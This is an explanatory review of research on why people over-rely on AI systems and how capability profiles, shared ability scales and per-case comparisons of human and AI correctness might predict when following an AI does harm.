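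Vafa and colleagues' evidence suggests that people anticipated GPT-4's failures no better than those of weaker models, but not that relying on GPT-4 did more harm. This is narrower than their conclusion that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes do a lot of harm. When mistakes have a weight of 99, right answers hardly count, so the score is roughly the average doubt people have about the questions that a model gets wrong. For all eight models, people thought the model had about a 61% or 62% chance of answering those questions correctly. Making fewer mistakes barely improves GPT-4's score, because the calculation divides by the highest possible total. The differences between the models' scores are also small enough that they could be due to chance, as the comparison used only 500 pairs of questions per model.

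According to *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024), one rule behind such inferences is that people expect an AI to struggle with whatever people struggle with. The study used 414 school mathematics problems and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. Its success was unrelated to this measure of difficulty, but participants expected it to be related. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants rated a person's chance of solving it about 6.5 points lower and ChatGPT's about 3.2 points lower. The smaller drop for ChatGPT suggests that participants partly understood that it differed from people. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

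### Human difficulty as a guide to AI errors

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, published in Nature, found that AI errors are related to human difficulty, so people can't simply learn to ignore difficulty when predicting them. They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting text. They measured each question's difficulty by asking participants what percentage of people would get it wrong. For adding 24,427 and 7,120, the figure was about 35%.

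In almost every case, the models made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder. The apparent conflict with Dreyfuss and Raux probably comes from the range of questions. Zhou and colleagues' addition problems ranged from one digit to 100 digits, while Dreyfuss and Raux used only school problems. How hard people find a question can be useful for predicting AI mistakes across a wide range of difficulty, even if it is useless within a narrow range.

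However, the models also failed on easy questions. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got even 60% of the easiest questions right, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one exception was GPT-4 on science questions, where its answers were almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Newer models declined to answer much less often than older ones and gave more wrong answers instead. A user who assumed that easy questions were safe would therefore often have been wrong.

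Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether the models' answers were correct. People rarely accepted wrong answers on only two kinds of question, easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, because those answers are simple to check. On hard questions, participants often accepted wrong answers even though they could tell that the questions were hard and so had good reason to expect errors. This counts against the idea that mistaken expectations are the whole problem, since a better idea of where the AI fails might not have been enough to prevent these mistakes.

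### The consultants' experiment

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals have the same difficulty in their own field. Their 2023 experiment included 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what AI can do, so two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant may lie on opposite sides of it.

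On 18 tasks that GPT-4 could handle, ranging from creative to analytical, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better results. The researchers chose another task, a business problem, because it was beyond GPT-4. According to a summary of the article, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), this problem required combining a spreadsheet with interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI. The abstract gives the drop as 19%, but it is 19 percentage points.

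Dell'Acqua and colleagues assigned consultants to groups at random, so roughly one in five of those using AI must have missed a right answer that they would have found without it. But the result comes from a single task chosen to make GPT-4 fail, so it doesn't show how often consultants face such tasks at work.

It also does not show why they went wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues think that the consultants could not easily tell where GPT-4's abilities ended, even in familiar work. The results fit that explanation, but the consultants may instead have known that GPT-4 was unreliable and skipped the checking, or found its argument persuasive. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask consultants beforehand how likely GPT-4 was to solve the problem, then see whether those who expected it to succeed went wrong more often.

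### Newer models

The models in these experiments all date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. Soon after their paper appeared, Zhou and colleagues published dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problem persisted in late 2024, but not how common it was, because the researchers picked them.

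Trying an AI on a similar task seems to be a poor way to anticipate its failures. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks based on the same dataset. A model that predicts one item in a set of records well may predict another badly, so a user who tests it on the first learns little about the second.

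The other approach is to ask the AI itself. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. Every model was overconfident. Overconfidence seemed to shrink as Anthropic's Claude models became more capable, but not among OpenAI's GPT models or Meta's Llama models. The test excluded step-by-step reasoning, because a model that can reason at length may solve the task before estimating its chances, so the results may not apply to the way many people now use these systems.

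An AI can also fail unpredictably on the same task. A study of medical assessment, also called *Beyond accuracy*, ran twelve models three times each. Several looked excellent on one run but failed completely on another, so a user who tried one of them only once could easily have misjudged it.

These studies measured what models do, not what users expect, so they don't show whether people now anticipate failures better. A more accurate AI gives people fewer wrong answers to accept, but also fewer chances to learn where it goes wrong. If an AI fails on one task in 100, someone who uses it five times a day will encounter a failure about every three weeks, and may not notice it.

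### When experience corrects expectations

People can revise their first impressions of an AI as they use it, but workers in Bansal and colleagues' study did so only under some conditions. They improved when the AI, Marvin, was wrong on most objects that fitted a rule, such as small circles, and never on other objects, though more irregular errors made learning harder. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, workers hardly improved, and only about half of them chose the best action even after many rounds.

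The payments may explain part of this. When Marvin was wrong on 15% of the remaining objects, accepting its recommendations on them earned an average of 1 cent each (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). Pressing the button earned nothing but was safe, so workers lost little by not learning when to trust Marvin.

Experience also did not fully correct people's expectations in a second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux. In each of 60 rounds, participants gave a mathematics problem to either a person or an AI and then saw whether their choice had succeeded. Easy problems were marked in blue and hard ones in green. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best strategy was therefore to give only the hard problems to the AI. But when participants made a final choice for 10 problems of each kind, 34% gave them all to the AI.

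That mistake was understandable and fairly minor. Participants never saw how the option they rejected would have done, and even trying each option 15 times on the easy problems would not reliably reveal a gap of 12 percentage points. Giving every problem to the AI would produce an average of 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best strategy. But beliefs about the AI also mattered. The AI in this group had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented it to another group as an impersonal "black box", only 15% gave it every problem. Each group had just under 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that making an AI seem less human can help people learn what it can do.

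People may cope well with an AI's strange failures if the pattern is clear. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, but the average bids of 23 and 25 cents did not differ reliably. Anthis and colleagues suggest that reliance depends on how clearly people can see where a tool fails, and not only on whether it fails where they would expect. For example, people rely on calculators without hesitation, although a calculator's abilities are nothing like a person's.

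The number of failures only slightly affected the bids. Participants bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. If they had expected the success rate they had seen to continue, the chance of winning 50 cents would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. It was reasonable to bid somewhat less than that, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves. But caution alone doesn't explain why their bids fell by only 6 cents when the value fell by 20. They seem to have learned less from the failures than they should have.

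All of these experiments showed people whether the AI had succeeded. At work, someone who accepts a wrong answer may never find out, or may find out too late to connect the damage with the AI. Even when people do receive feedback, it can correct their expectations only if the failures follow a pattern they can recognise.

Accurate expectations can become wrong when the AI changes. Suppose an AI processes 100 invoices and gets only the 20 in foreign currencies wrong. A bookkeeper who has learned this does those 20 by hand and accepts the rest, so all 100 are right. An update then makes the AI right on all the foreign invoices but wrong on 10 domestic ones. If the bookkeeper still does only the foreign invoices by hand, 10 mistakes get through, even though the AI now gets 90 invoices right instead of 80. Bansal and colleagues report finding such an effect in a separate study, where updating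 to a more accurate AI could make the team perform worse.

They call an update backward compatible if the new version still gets right what the old version got right. In the example, the new version does so on 70 of 80 invoices. They recommend that developers train new versions to avoid new errors in cases where users have learned to trust the AI, though this may reduce accuracy elsewhere. Another option is to stop relying on users' impressions of the AI. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue that such impressions go out of date with each new model, while the abilities a job requires change much more slowly. They therefore ask workers only which abilities their tasks require, and test the AI for those abilities separately.

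## Comparing people and AI systems on common ability scales

One remedy for misjudging what an AI system can do is to measure its abilities. Researchers rate how much of each ability a task demands, estimate how much of it a person or an AI system has, and predict success from the difference. Prunty and colleagues compare this to the high jump. A coach who knows an athlete can clear two metres can predict the athlete will fail at three. Knowing that the athlete has cleared 85% of all jumps is much less useful, because that figure depends on how high the bars were.

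A capability profile gives the level that a person or an AI system reaches on each ability. An AI system's profile shows which tasks it is likely to get wrong. Its user's profile, on the same scales, shows which of those tasks the user could have done alone, and these are the tasks where overreliance could do harm.

### Rating questions and measuring abilities

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed 18 scales for this purpose in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover volume and unusualness, which make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get right than one addition, and an unusual question is harder than a common one because a model may have memorised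 the common one. A nineteenth rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

Each scale has a rubric, a scoring guide that describes demand levels from 0 to "5 and above" and gives three example questions for each level. In one puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look for it, one has to understand that she still believes it is in the basket. Zhou and colleagues suggest this question might be at level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. For knowledge, the levels roughly follow the stages of education from elementary school to graduate school. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people should be able to answer questions at each level as at the level below.

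The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which are standard test collections for AI. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. Agreement between GPT-4o and this consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. Before the discussion, the five researchers' agreement with one another averaged 0.83.

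They then tested 15 language models on the questions. They define a model's ability as the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. To estimate it for one scale, they use only questions on which no other demand is higher, so a failure probably reflects a lack of that ability. For knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of them right and had an estimated ability of 4.3.

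Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions to the test would lower the model's accuracy below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. An ability level is therefore a better basis than a test score for predicting how a model will do on different work. However, it marks only the difficulty at which a model succeeds about half the time, so a model with an ability of 4 fails about half of the questions at level 4.

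The profiles also show differences that a single score would hide. Larger models scored higher on knowledge. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better at mathematics and logic. They also did better at understanding other minds, but only about 300 questions tested this.

### How well the scales predict success

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model whose levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question whose demands on those abilities are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model falls short only on the second ability, so its profile can explain the failure as well as predict it. For their main test, they trained a separate statistical predictor for each model rather than simply subtracting demands from abilities. Each predictor learned from the 19 ratings which questions its model tends to get right.

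They compared it with two predictors that work from the text of the question, one using a fine-tuned language model and the other using averaged word representations. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in Nature under the same title, adding results for the predictor when it is given only some of the ratings. The table shows the chance that each predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

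| Predictor | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged word representations | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Only volume, unusualness and guessing | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Only the 16 abilities and fields of knowledge | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

The ratings are most useful on unfamiliar material, where users most need a forecast. But with a score of 0.75, the predictor still gets the order wrong for one pair in four. On new benchmarks, OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, was harder to predict than the average model, with a score of 0.71.

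The fourth row shows that a predictor can do fairly well without any ratings of cognitive ability or knowledge, since long, unusual questions with many possible answers are harder. The fifth row is more encouraging, because the ratings for abilities and fields of knowledge alone do almost as well as all 19 together.

*Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team, used ratings on 16 of the scales to choose small, varied samples of test questions. It predicted a model's full score on a large leaderboard from the model's answers to 0.25% of the questions, with an average error of 3.2%. This reduces the testing a model needs, but predicting a total score is much easier than predicting which answers will be wrong.

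The Nature supplement also tests a simpler method, subtracting demands from abilities. A formula turns each of the 18 gaps into a chance of success, adds the chance of guessing the answer, and takes an average. It scored between 0.74 and 0.76, depending on the type of average, although the supplement does not mention setting aside new questions for this test. The formula's predicted success rates were off by 11 to 21 percentage points on average, compared with about one point for the trained predictor on familiar tasks.

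This weakness matters for overreliance because deciding whether a person should follow an AI requires comparing the AI's chance of success with the person's, and an error of 11 percentage points can easily reverse the answer. Choosing between two AI systems may require only knowing which is more likely to succeed.

### A task that needs two abilities

Most work needs several abilities at once, so any forecast depends on how strengths and weaknesses combine. Prunty and colleagues start from the margin by which an agent exceeds or falls short of each demand:

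margin = ability − slope × demand

They combine the margins and turn the result into a probability:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(intercept + combined margin))

The slope sets how much harder each demand level is than the one below, and the intercept sets the chance of success when the combined margin is zero. If the intercept is 0, that chance is 50%.

In an invented example, someone has to draw up a conference timetable, which requires factual knowledge at level 2 and planning at level 3. The AI knows a great deal but plans poorly, while the person is moderately good at both. The slope is 1 and the intercept is 0.

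| | Factual knowledge | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Demand of the task | 2 | 3 |
| AI's level | 4 | 2 |
| Person's level | 2.5 | 3 |
| AI's margin | 2 | −1 |
| Person's margin | 0.5 | 0 |

One way to combine the margins is to average them, which lets a strength make up for a weakness. Prunty and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets what they meant to do but copes by planning carefully. Another way is to use only the lowest margin. For example, someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive if they haven't learned to operate a car.

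Prunty and colleagues use a formula that covers both rules and everything in between:

combined margin = −(1 ÷ *t*) × ln(average of e^(−*t* × margin))

When *t* is close to zero, this gives the plain average, and as *t* grows, it approaches the lowest margin. They set *t* to 1. For the conference timetable, the three rules give these results:

| Rule | AI's combined margin | AI's chance | Person's combined margin | Person's chance |
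|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| In between (*t* = 1) | −0.36 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Weakest ability decides | −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.50 |

The AI should draw up the timetable if the margins are averaged, but the person should if the choice depends on the weakest ability. The abilities and demands are the same in both cases, so measuring them more precisely would not settle who should do it. In this example, the recommendation switches from the AI to the person once *t* exceeds about 0.23, so even a mild penalty for weaknesses reverses it.

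Prunty and colleagues chose their value of *t* using simulations rather than observations of people or AI systems doing real tasks. They invented 20 agents with known abilities, simulated their answers, and checked how well their method could recover the abilities from those answers. The mean correlation between true and estimated abilities was 0.79 with averaging and 0.84 with *t* at 1. Setting *t* to 2 gave a slightly higher mean but did worse on the ability that was hardest to recover.

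Each simulation used the same rule to produce the answers and to analyse them, so it shows only which rule makes abilities easier to measure. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and leave testing on real tasks to future work. The formula in the Nature supplement offers a little evidence from actual AI answers. It ranked questions slightly better than an ordinary mean (0.76 compared with 0.74) when low chances pulled the average down more, but no better when they counted even more heavily. The right rule probably also differs between tasks, as the examples of planning and driving suggest.

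### Matching AI systems to jobs

Prunty and colleagues applied their method to six AI systems from Google and OpenAI. They began with 18 abilities that most adults share, such as working memory, and had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash rate about 19,500 test questions on how much of each ability they demand. They dropped attention and one other ability because the two models' ratings of them hardly agreed. They merged the remaining 16 into eight broader dimensions because questions that demand one ability often demand others too. If logic puzzles nearly always require planning as well as logical reasoning, one cannot tell from a wrong answer which ability was lacking.

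All six systems had similarly shaped profiles. They were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions, reasoning about how to use objects, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. Gemini 3.1 Pro stood out mainly for planning, with an estimated level of 4.25, compared with 2.37 for the next best system.

To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed 410 employees in fields ranging from warehousing to programming. Each chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they designed an imaginary "robot helper" by choosing five of the 18 abilities and dividing 100 points among them.

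These points measure how important an ability is, not how much of it the work demands. Arithmetic may be the most important ability for giving customers the right change, but the sums are easy. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge might give arithmetic the same number of points, although that work demands a much higher level. Prunty and colleagues therefore could not put employees' answers into the margin formula. Instead, they averaged each AI system's abilities, weighted by importance. The result shows which system suits an activity better, but not how likely that system is to succeed.

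Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. An employer who ignored the survey and picked the system with the highest overall ability would have made the same choice. Prunty and colleagues explain that the weights differ little because nearly every activity relies on the same core of knowledge, language and planning. That may be true when activities are defined so broadly that "problem solving" counts as one. But ranking the same AI first for every activity does not yet show where people should be wary of it.

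The survey may also miss the most dangerous gaps. Employees rarely chose abilities such as keeping track of hidden objects, probably because any adult can do this without thinking. Yet the AI systems were weakest at this. If a warehouse worker doesn't choose the ability, it gets no weight, and the AI looks better suited to warehouse work than it is. Rating the demands of actual tasks with a rubric, as the researchers did for test questions, would reduce this problem.

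Prunty and colleagues did not profile any people or measure whether anyone relied on an AI. They call profiling workers the most consequential next step.

### Placing people on the same scales

Profiling people is harder than profiling AI systems because a person can't answer 19,500 questions. Prunty and colleagues suggest giving people a well-chosen selection, but a short test leaves more uncertainty about their level. In the example above, someone whose level exactly matches the demand has a 50% chance of success. If the estimate of their level could be off by half a point either way, that chance could be anywhere from 38% to 62%.

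Comparing people and AI systems also requires a common intercept. In the formula, raising all of an agent's abilities by one level and lowering its intercept by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. So when Prunty and colleagues gave each simulated agent its own intercept, they could recover its relative strengths but not its overall level. They solved this by assuming that all AI systems share one intercept. To compare an AI system with a person, researchers would have to extend that assumption to people, who get tired and make mistakes on questions well within their ability.

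A further problem is what the levels mean. Level 4 in planning and level 4 in language are both high, but they need not be equally rare among people. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, try to fix this by tying every level to the share of the world's population that could succeed. They object that "human level" in AI research often means the average of whoever was easy to recruit, such as students or online workers. Their level is:

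level = −log_*B*(share of people who succeed)

If the base *B* is 10, one person in ten succeeds at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. A question that 3% of people can answer is at level 1.5. If the base were 3, the same question would be at level 3.2. Romero and colleagues therefore estimate a base for each ability, so that a given level is equally rare across abilities.

The data on people come from published results of school tests such as PISA, reasoning tests and the UK Biobank health study. None of these covers the whole world, so a language model estimates the share of all people who would answer each question correctly. It bases the estimate on the question, a description of the people who took the test and the share who got it right. The estimate accounts for differences in age, schooling and health, and for how much adults forget after leaving school.

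To check this, Romero and colleagues had language models predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. The best version made only small errors and mostly kept questions in the right order of difficulty. This is a reasonable test of the method, but predicting the whole world's results from those of 15-year-olds who took PISA is much harder. Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity, so researchers can't check the final estimates directly.

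With the scales adjusted this way, Romero and colleagues find that current AI systems are further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities. This fits the profiles Prunty and colleagues found and suggests that people could do the most damage by following a knowledgeable AI on tasks that depend on other abilities.

Even a perfect world scale would not show whether a particular user is better than the AI. A level of accounting knowledge that one adult in a hundred reaches is ordinary among accountants. To predict whether accountants will over-rely on an AI, their employer would need to know their levels. The world scale would still let the employer compare those levels with the AI's.

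### Doubts about the scales

The first doubt is about letting AI models rate the questions used to test AI models. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rating model only applies a rubric that people wrote and is not itself being judged. This addresses the concern about circularity better than the concern about inaccuracy. On the 16 abilities they kept, the correlation between the two models' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.81, although the ratings were within one level of each other on at least 74% of questions. Even an error of one level matters, because with a slope of 1 and a single ability, it can change a predicted chance of 50% to 27% or 73%.

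The ratings must contain real information, because they predict success on questions the predictor has never seen. They also predict better than two simpler ways of classifying questions. Zhou and colleagues applied their formula to Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort questions by the kind of thinking required, and to a list of six common uses of chatbots. These scored 0.70 and 0.67 at best, compared with 0.76 for the ability scales. But good predictions do not prove that each scale measures what its name suggests. Several scales rise and fall together, so a rating for "logical reasoning" may partly reflect general difficulty. This matters little for predicting failure, but it matters more if an employer uses the profile to decide which skill a person should contribute.

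Another objection is that both teams relied on written questions that a computer could mark. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks that require long texts or have several good answers, which excludes much office work. Prunty and colleagues say that their questions involve too little long-term planning and tool use, where AI systems seem weakest. They also tested models on their own, while many people now use AI agents with memory and software tools that may make up for a model's weaknesses. A profile of the model may therefore underrate the system that people use.

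The questions are also too easy for the strongest systems. None of Prunty and colleagues' questions reached level 5 on any of the eight dimensions. Zhou and colleagues had some level-5 questions, but the best models answered a good share of them correctly. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide "5 and above" into levels 5 to 10. Users of a very capable AI most need to know where it starts to fail, and researchers cannot find that out without harder questions.

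The most serious objection to common scales is that an AI may do a task differently from a person. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning and practised skill, while AI systems often succeed by matching statistical patterns. If so, a rating of how much planning a program requires describes how people would write it. An AI with a low planning score might perfectly write a program rated as requiring a lot of planning, but fail on one that requires little planning and is unlike anything in its training data.

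The results so far suggest that this objection is partly right. If the way people solve problems had nothing to do with the way AI systems solve them, rubrics based on human abilities would not predict AI success as well as they do. But the predictions are far from perfect, and differences in how people and AI systems solve problems could explain some of the failures. Prunty and colleagues conclude that researchers would have to settle this by comparing the predictions with what happens when people use AI systems in practice, rather than by refining the scales.

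### Assigning AI a role by type of task

Many organisations will not have the time or data to build capability profiles. A simpler approach is to decide what role AI should play from a few general features of the task. Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, sort tasks by risk, meaning the cost of a mistake, and by complexity. With three levels of each, this gives nine kinds of task, and they match these to three main roles for AI:

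- An autonomous AI does simple, low-risk work with little supervision.
- An assistive AI works alongside a person, for example by proposing marketing strategies from which the person chooses.
- An adversarial AI criticises decisions that people make in complex, high-risk situations.

They recommend that people closely supervise the AI in simple but high-risk work, such as dispensing medication. They also allow for people's preferences, since parents may want to read bedtime stories to their children even if an AI could do it.

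This scheme accounts for the severity of failures, which capability profiles leave out. An AI might have a 95% chance of success both at writing a birthday rhyme and at calculating a drug dose, but only the wrong dose could kill someone. The scheme also takes little effort to apply and does not need new tests for every model.

However, neither risk nor complexity shows whether the AI or the person is better at the task. Afroogh and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which the relative ability of people and AI was a better predictor of whether working together helped than the type of task was. Their scheme is meant to match tasks to AI capabilities but includes no way to measure those capabilities.

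Some of its advice also seems inconsistent. Afroogh and colleagues argue that people should never work entirely without AI, yet they cite a healthcare study in which it was sometimes better not to use AI at all for patients at intermediate risk, whose cases were the most uncertain. They treat this as evidence about tasks of intermediate risk, but the patients' risk seems to be their chance of being ill rather than the harm a mistake would do. A scheme of this kind is useful for deciding how carefully to supervise an AI, but not for predicting where it will fail.

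### From predicted success to predicted overreliance

The harm from overreliance depends on how often a person and an AI succeed, but also on which tasks people expect the AI to do well and whether they can tell when an answer is wrong. Even good estimates of success rates would therefore not be enough to predict that harm.

In the conference example with *t* at 1, suppose the task comes up 100 times. The AI gets about 59 timetables wrong. If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, the person would have got about 33 of those 59 right. The expected number of right answers lost through overreliance is then:

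right answers lost = 33 × share of tasks handed to the AI × share of its errors that go unnoticed

This assumes that people choose which tasks to hand over at random, and that when they notice an error, they do as well as they would have done alone. Three invented groups of users with identical abilities could then have very different results:

| Users | Share handed to the AI | Share of errors missed | Right answers lost per 100 tasks |
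|---|---|---|---|
| Expect the AI to plan well and find errors hard to spot | 80% | 50% | 13 |
| Expect the AI to plan badly and find errors hard to spot | 10% | 50% | 2 |
| Expect the AI to plan well and find errors easy to spot | 80% | 10% | 3 |

The capability profiles are the same for all three groups, but the first group loses several times as much as the others. Researchers could estimate people's expectations by asking them beforehand how likely the AI is to succeed, or by predicting their beliefs from what they have seen the AI do, as Vafa and colleagues did.

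Checking an answer could have its own demand ratings, separate from those for producing it. Drawing up a timetable may require planning at level 3, while noticing that two talks are in the same room at the same time may require only level 1. For other tasks, checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. Someone who cannot follow a legal argument cannot write it or find its flaws. Such a person is likely to miss the AI's errors, but there are also fewer cases where the AI could lead them to give up a correct answer of their own.

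Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Prunty and colleagues measure expectations, checking or reliance. To test the whole chain, researchers would have to profile the abilities of both the AI and a group of people, rate the demands of a set of tasks, and record where people expect the AI to succeed and how well they can check its work. They would then predict on which tasks people would do worse with the AI than without it. Finally, they would randomly assign people to work with or without the AI and see whether those using it did worse on the predicted tasks.

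Such a study would also have to check whether the person's errors are independent of the AI's. An ambiguous instruction, for example, might mislead both. A capability profile cannot show this because it gives the same forecast for every task with the same demands, but someone deciding whether to accept a timetable needs to know whether that specific timetable is likely to be wrong.

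## Comparing the person and the AI on each case

Many AI systems give a confidence with each answer, such as 60% for one loan application and 95% for the next. Designers often pick a cut-off and encourage people to doubt any answer below it, but whether to follow the AI also depends on how likely the person is to be right. If the AI has a 60% chance of being right about an application and the loan officer only 50%, the officer should follow the AI despite its low confidence. If the AI has a 75% chance and the officer 90%, the officer should overrule it.

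*Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei et al., 2023) compares the person's and the AI's correctness likelihoods, the estimated chances that each is right on a particular case. Unlike a forecast from a capability profile, a correctness likelihood can differ between two loan applications that look equally hard.

### Estimating the person's chance of being right

Ma and colleagues used the AI's confidence score to estimate its chance of being right on each case. The AI was a simple statistical model whose confidence matched how often it was right. They couldn't do the same for people, because a small study found no significant relationship between people's stated confidence and their accuracy. Instead, they estimated each person's chance of being right from how that person would decide similar cases.

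The task was to judge whether someone in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year, given their age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours. The estimate takes four steps:

1. The user judges 20 people without help from the AI.
2. A program works out if-then rules that fit the user's answers, such as "more than $50,000 if married and over 40".
3. The user corrects any rules that seem wrong.
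4. For each new case, the program finds the ten most similar people whose income is known and checks how often the user's rules give the right answer for them.

Closer matches count for more. If a match is at distance *d* from the new case, its score is:

weight = 2 ÷ (2 + *d*)

score = weight × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if they are wrong) + (1 − weight) × 0.5

The user's correctness likelihood is the average of the ten scores. A distant match is weak evidence about the new case, so its score stays close to 0.5, the chance of guessing correctly.

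In an invented example, the AI is 62% confident that a woman earns more than $50,000, and two users both think she earns less. All ten matches are at distance 0.5, so each has a weight of 0.8 and scores 0.9 if the user's rules are right and 0.1 if they are wrong.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the user's rules get right | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| User's correctness likelihood | 0.58 | 0.82 |
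| AI's correctness likelihood | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Advice from a 70% cut-off | Doubt the AI | Doubt the AI |
| Advice from the comparison | Follow the AI | Keep own answer |
| Chance that the AI is right when they disagree | 54% | 26% |

The last row assumes that the user's errors are independent of the AI's. When the first user and the AI disagree, either only the AI is right (0.62 × 0.42 = 0.26) or only the user is (0.58 × 0.38 = 0.22), so the AI is right in 54% of disagreements. If the errors are related, the comparison can favour the wrong party, as Peng and colleagues' theorem shows.

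The estimate is also coarse. If the first user's rules had been right on one more match, the likelihood would have risen to 0.66 and the advice would have reversed. The formula also favours the AI on unusual cases. At distance 2, even a user whose rules are right on all ten matches gets a likelihood of 0.75, so the program would advise following an AI that is 80% confident.

Ma and colleagues tested the estimates on 30 people who judged another 20 cases alone. The corrected rules predicted 80.7% of their answers and the uncorrected rules 77.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. When only the person or only the AI was right, the comparison identified which one was right 76.4% of the time, while a 70% cut-off on the AI's confidence did so 66.7% of the time.

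### Three interfaces built on the comparison

Ma and colleagues then designed three interfaces that use the comparison:

- *Direct display* shows both likelihoods next to the AI's answer.
- *Adaptive workflow* shows the AI's answer immediately if the AI's likelihood is higher. Otherwise, users must answer first and can then revise their answer.
- *Adaptive recommendation* hides the AI's answer if the user's likelihood is higher, and shows only which features of the case influenced the AI.

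They randomly assigned people to use one of these interfaces, work without AI, or see the AI's answer and confidence. The results cover 289 people, who each judged 20 cases. The AI was right on 14 of the 20 (70%).

| Group | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and confidence | 72.0% |
| Direct display | 75.8% |
| Adaptive workflow | 76.7% |
| Adaptive recommendation | 75.4% |

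People using each of the three interfaces did better than either the AI or people alone, but only those using adaptive workflow beat the group that saw the AI's confidence by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The benefit came from people following the AI less often when it was wrong. When it was right, they followed it about as often as the confidence group did.

Ma and colleagues attribute the modest gains partly to a shortage of cases where only one party was right, but there was only one right party in about 30% of cases. People working alone were right on about 80% of the cases the AI got right, which implies about 54% of those it got wrong. Choosing the correct answer whenever either party had it would have given an accuracy of about 86%. Some of the human successes must have been lucky guesses that no method could predict, but inaccurate estimates and people's reluctance to use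 them probably also reduced accuracy.

When the AI was wrong but had the higher estimated likelihood of being right, the interfaces steered people towards its mistake. Some people using adaptive recommendation seem to have got used to working without the AI's answers. They did worse than the confidence group on cases where the AI was right but unsure. With direct display, 23% of people doubted the program's estimate of their ability, and 25% ignored the likelihoods.

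The experiment also had no group whose interface changed at random. Adaptive workflow may have helped simply because it made people answer first on some cases, whether or not the program chose the right ones. Direct display doesn't have this problem, but its advantage over the confidence group was less certain.

### Knowing one's own ability

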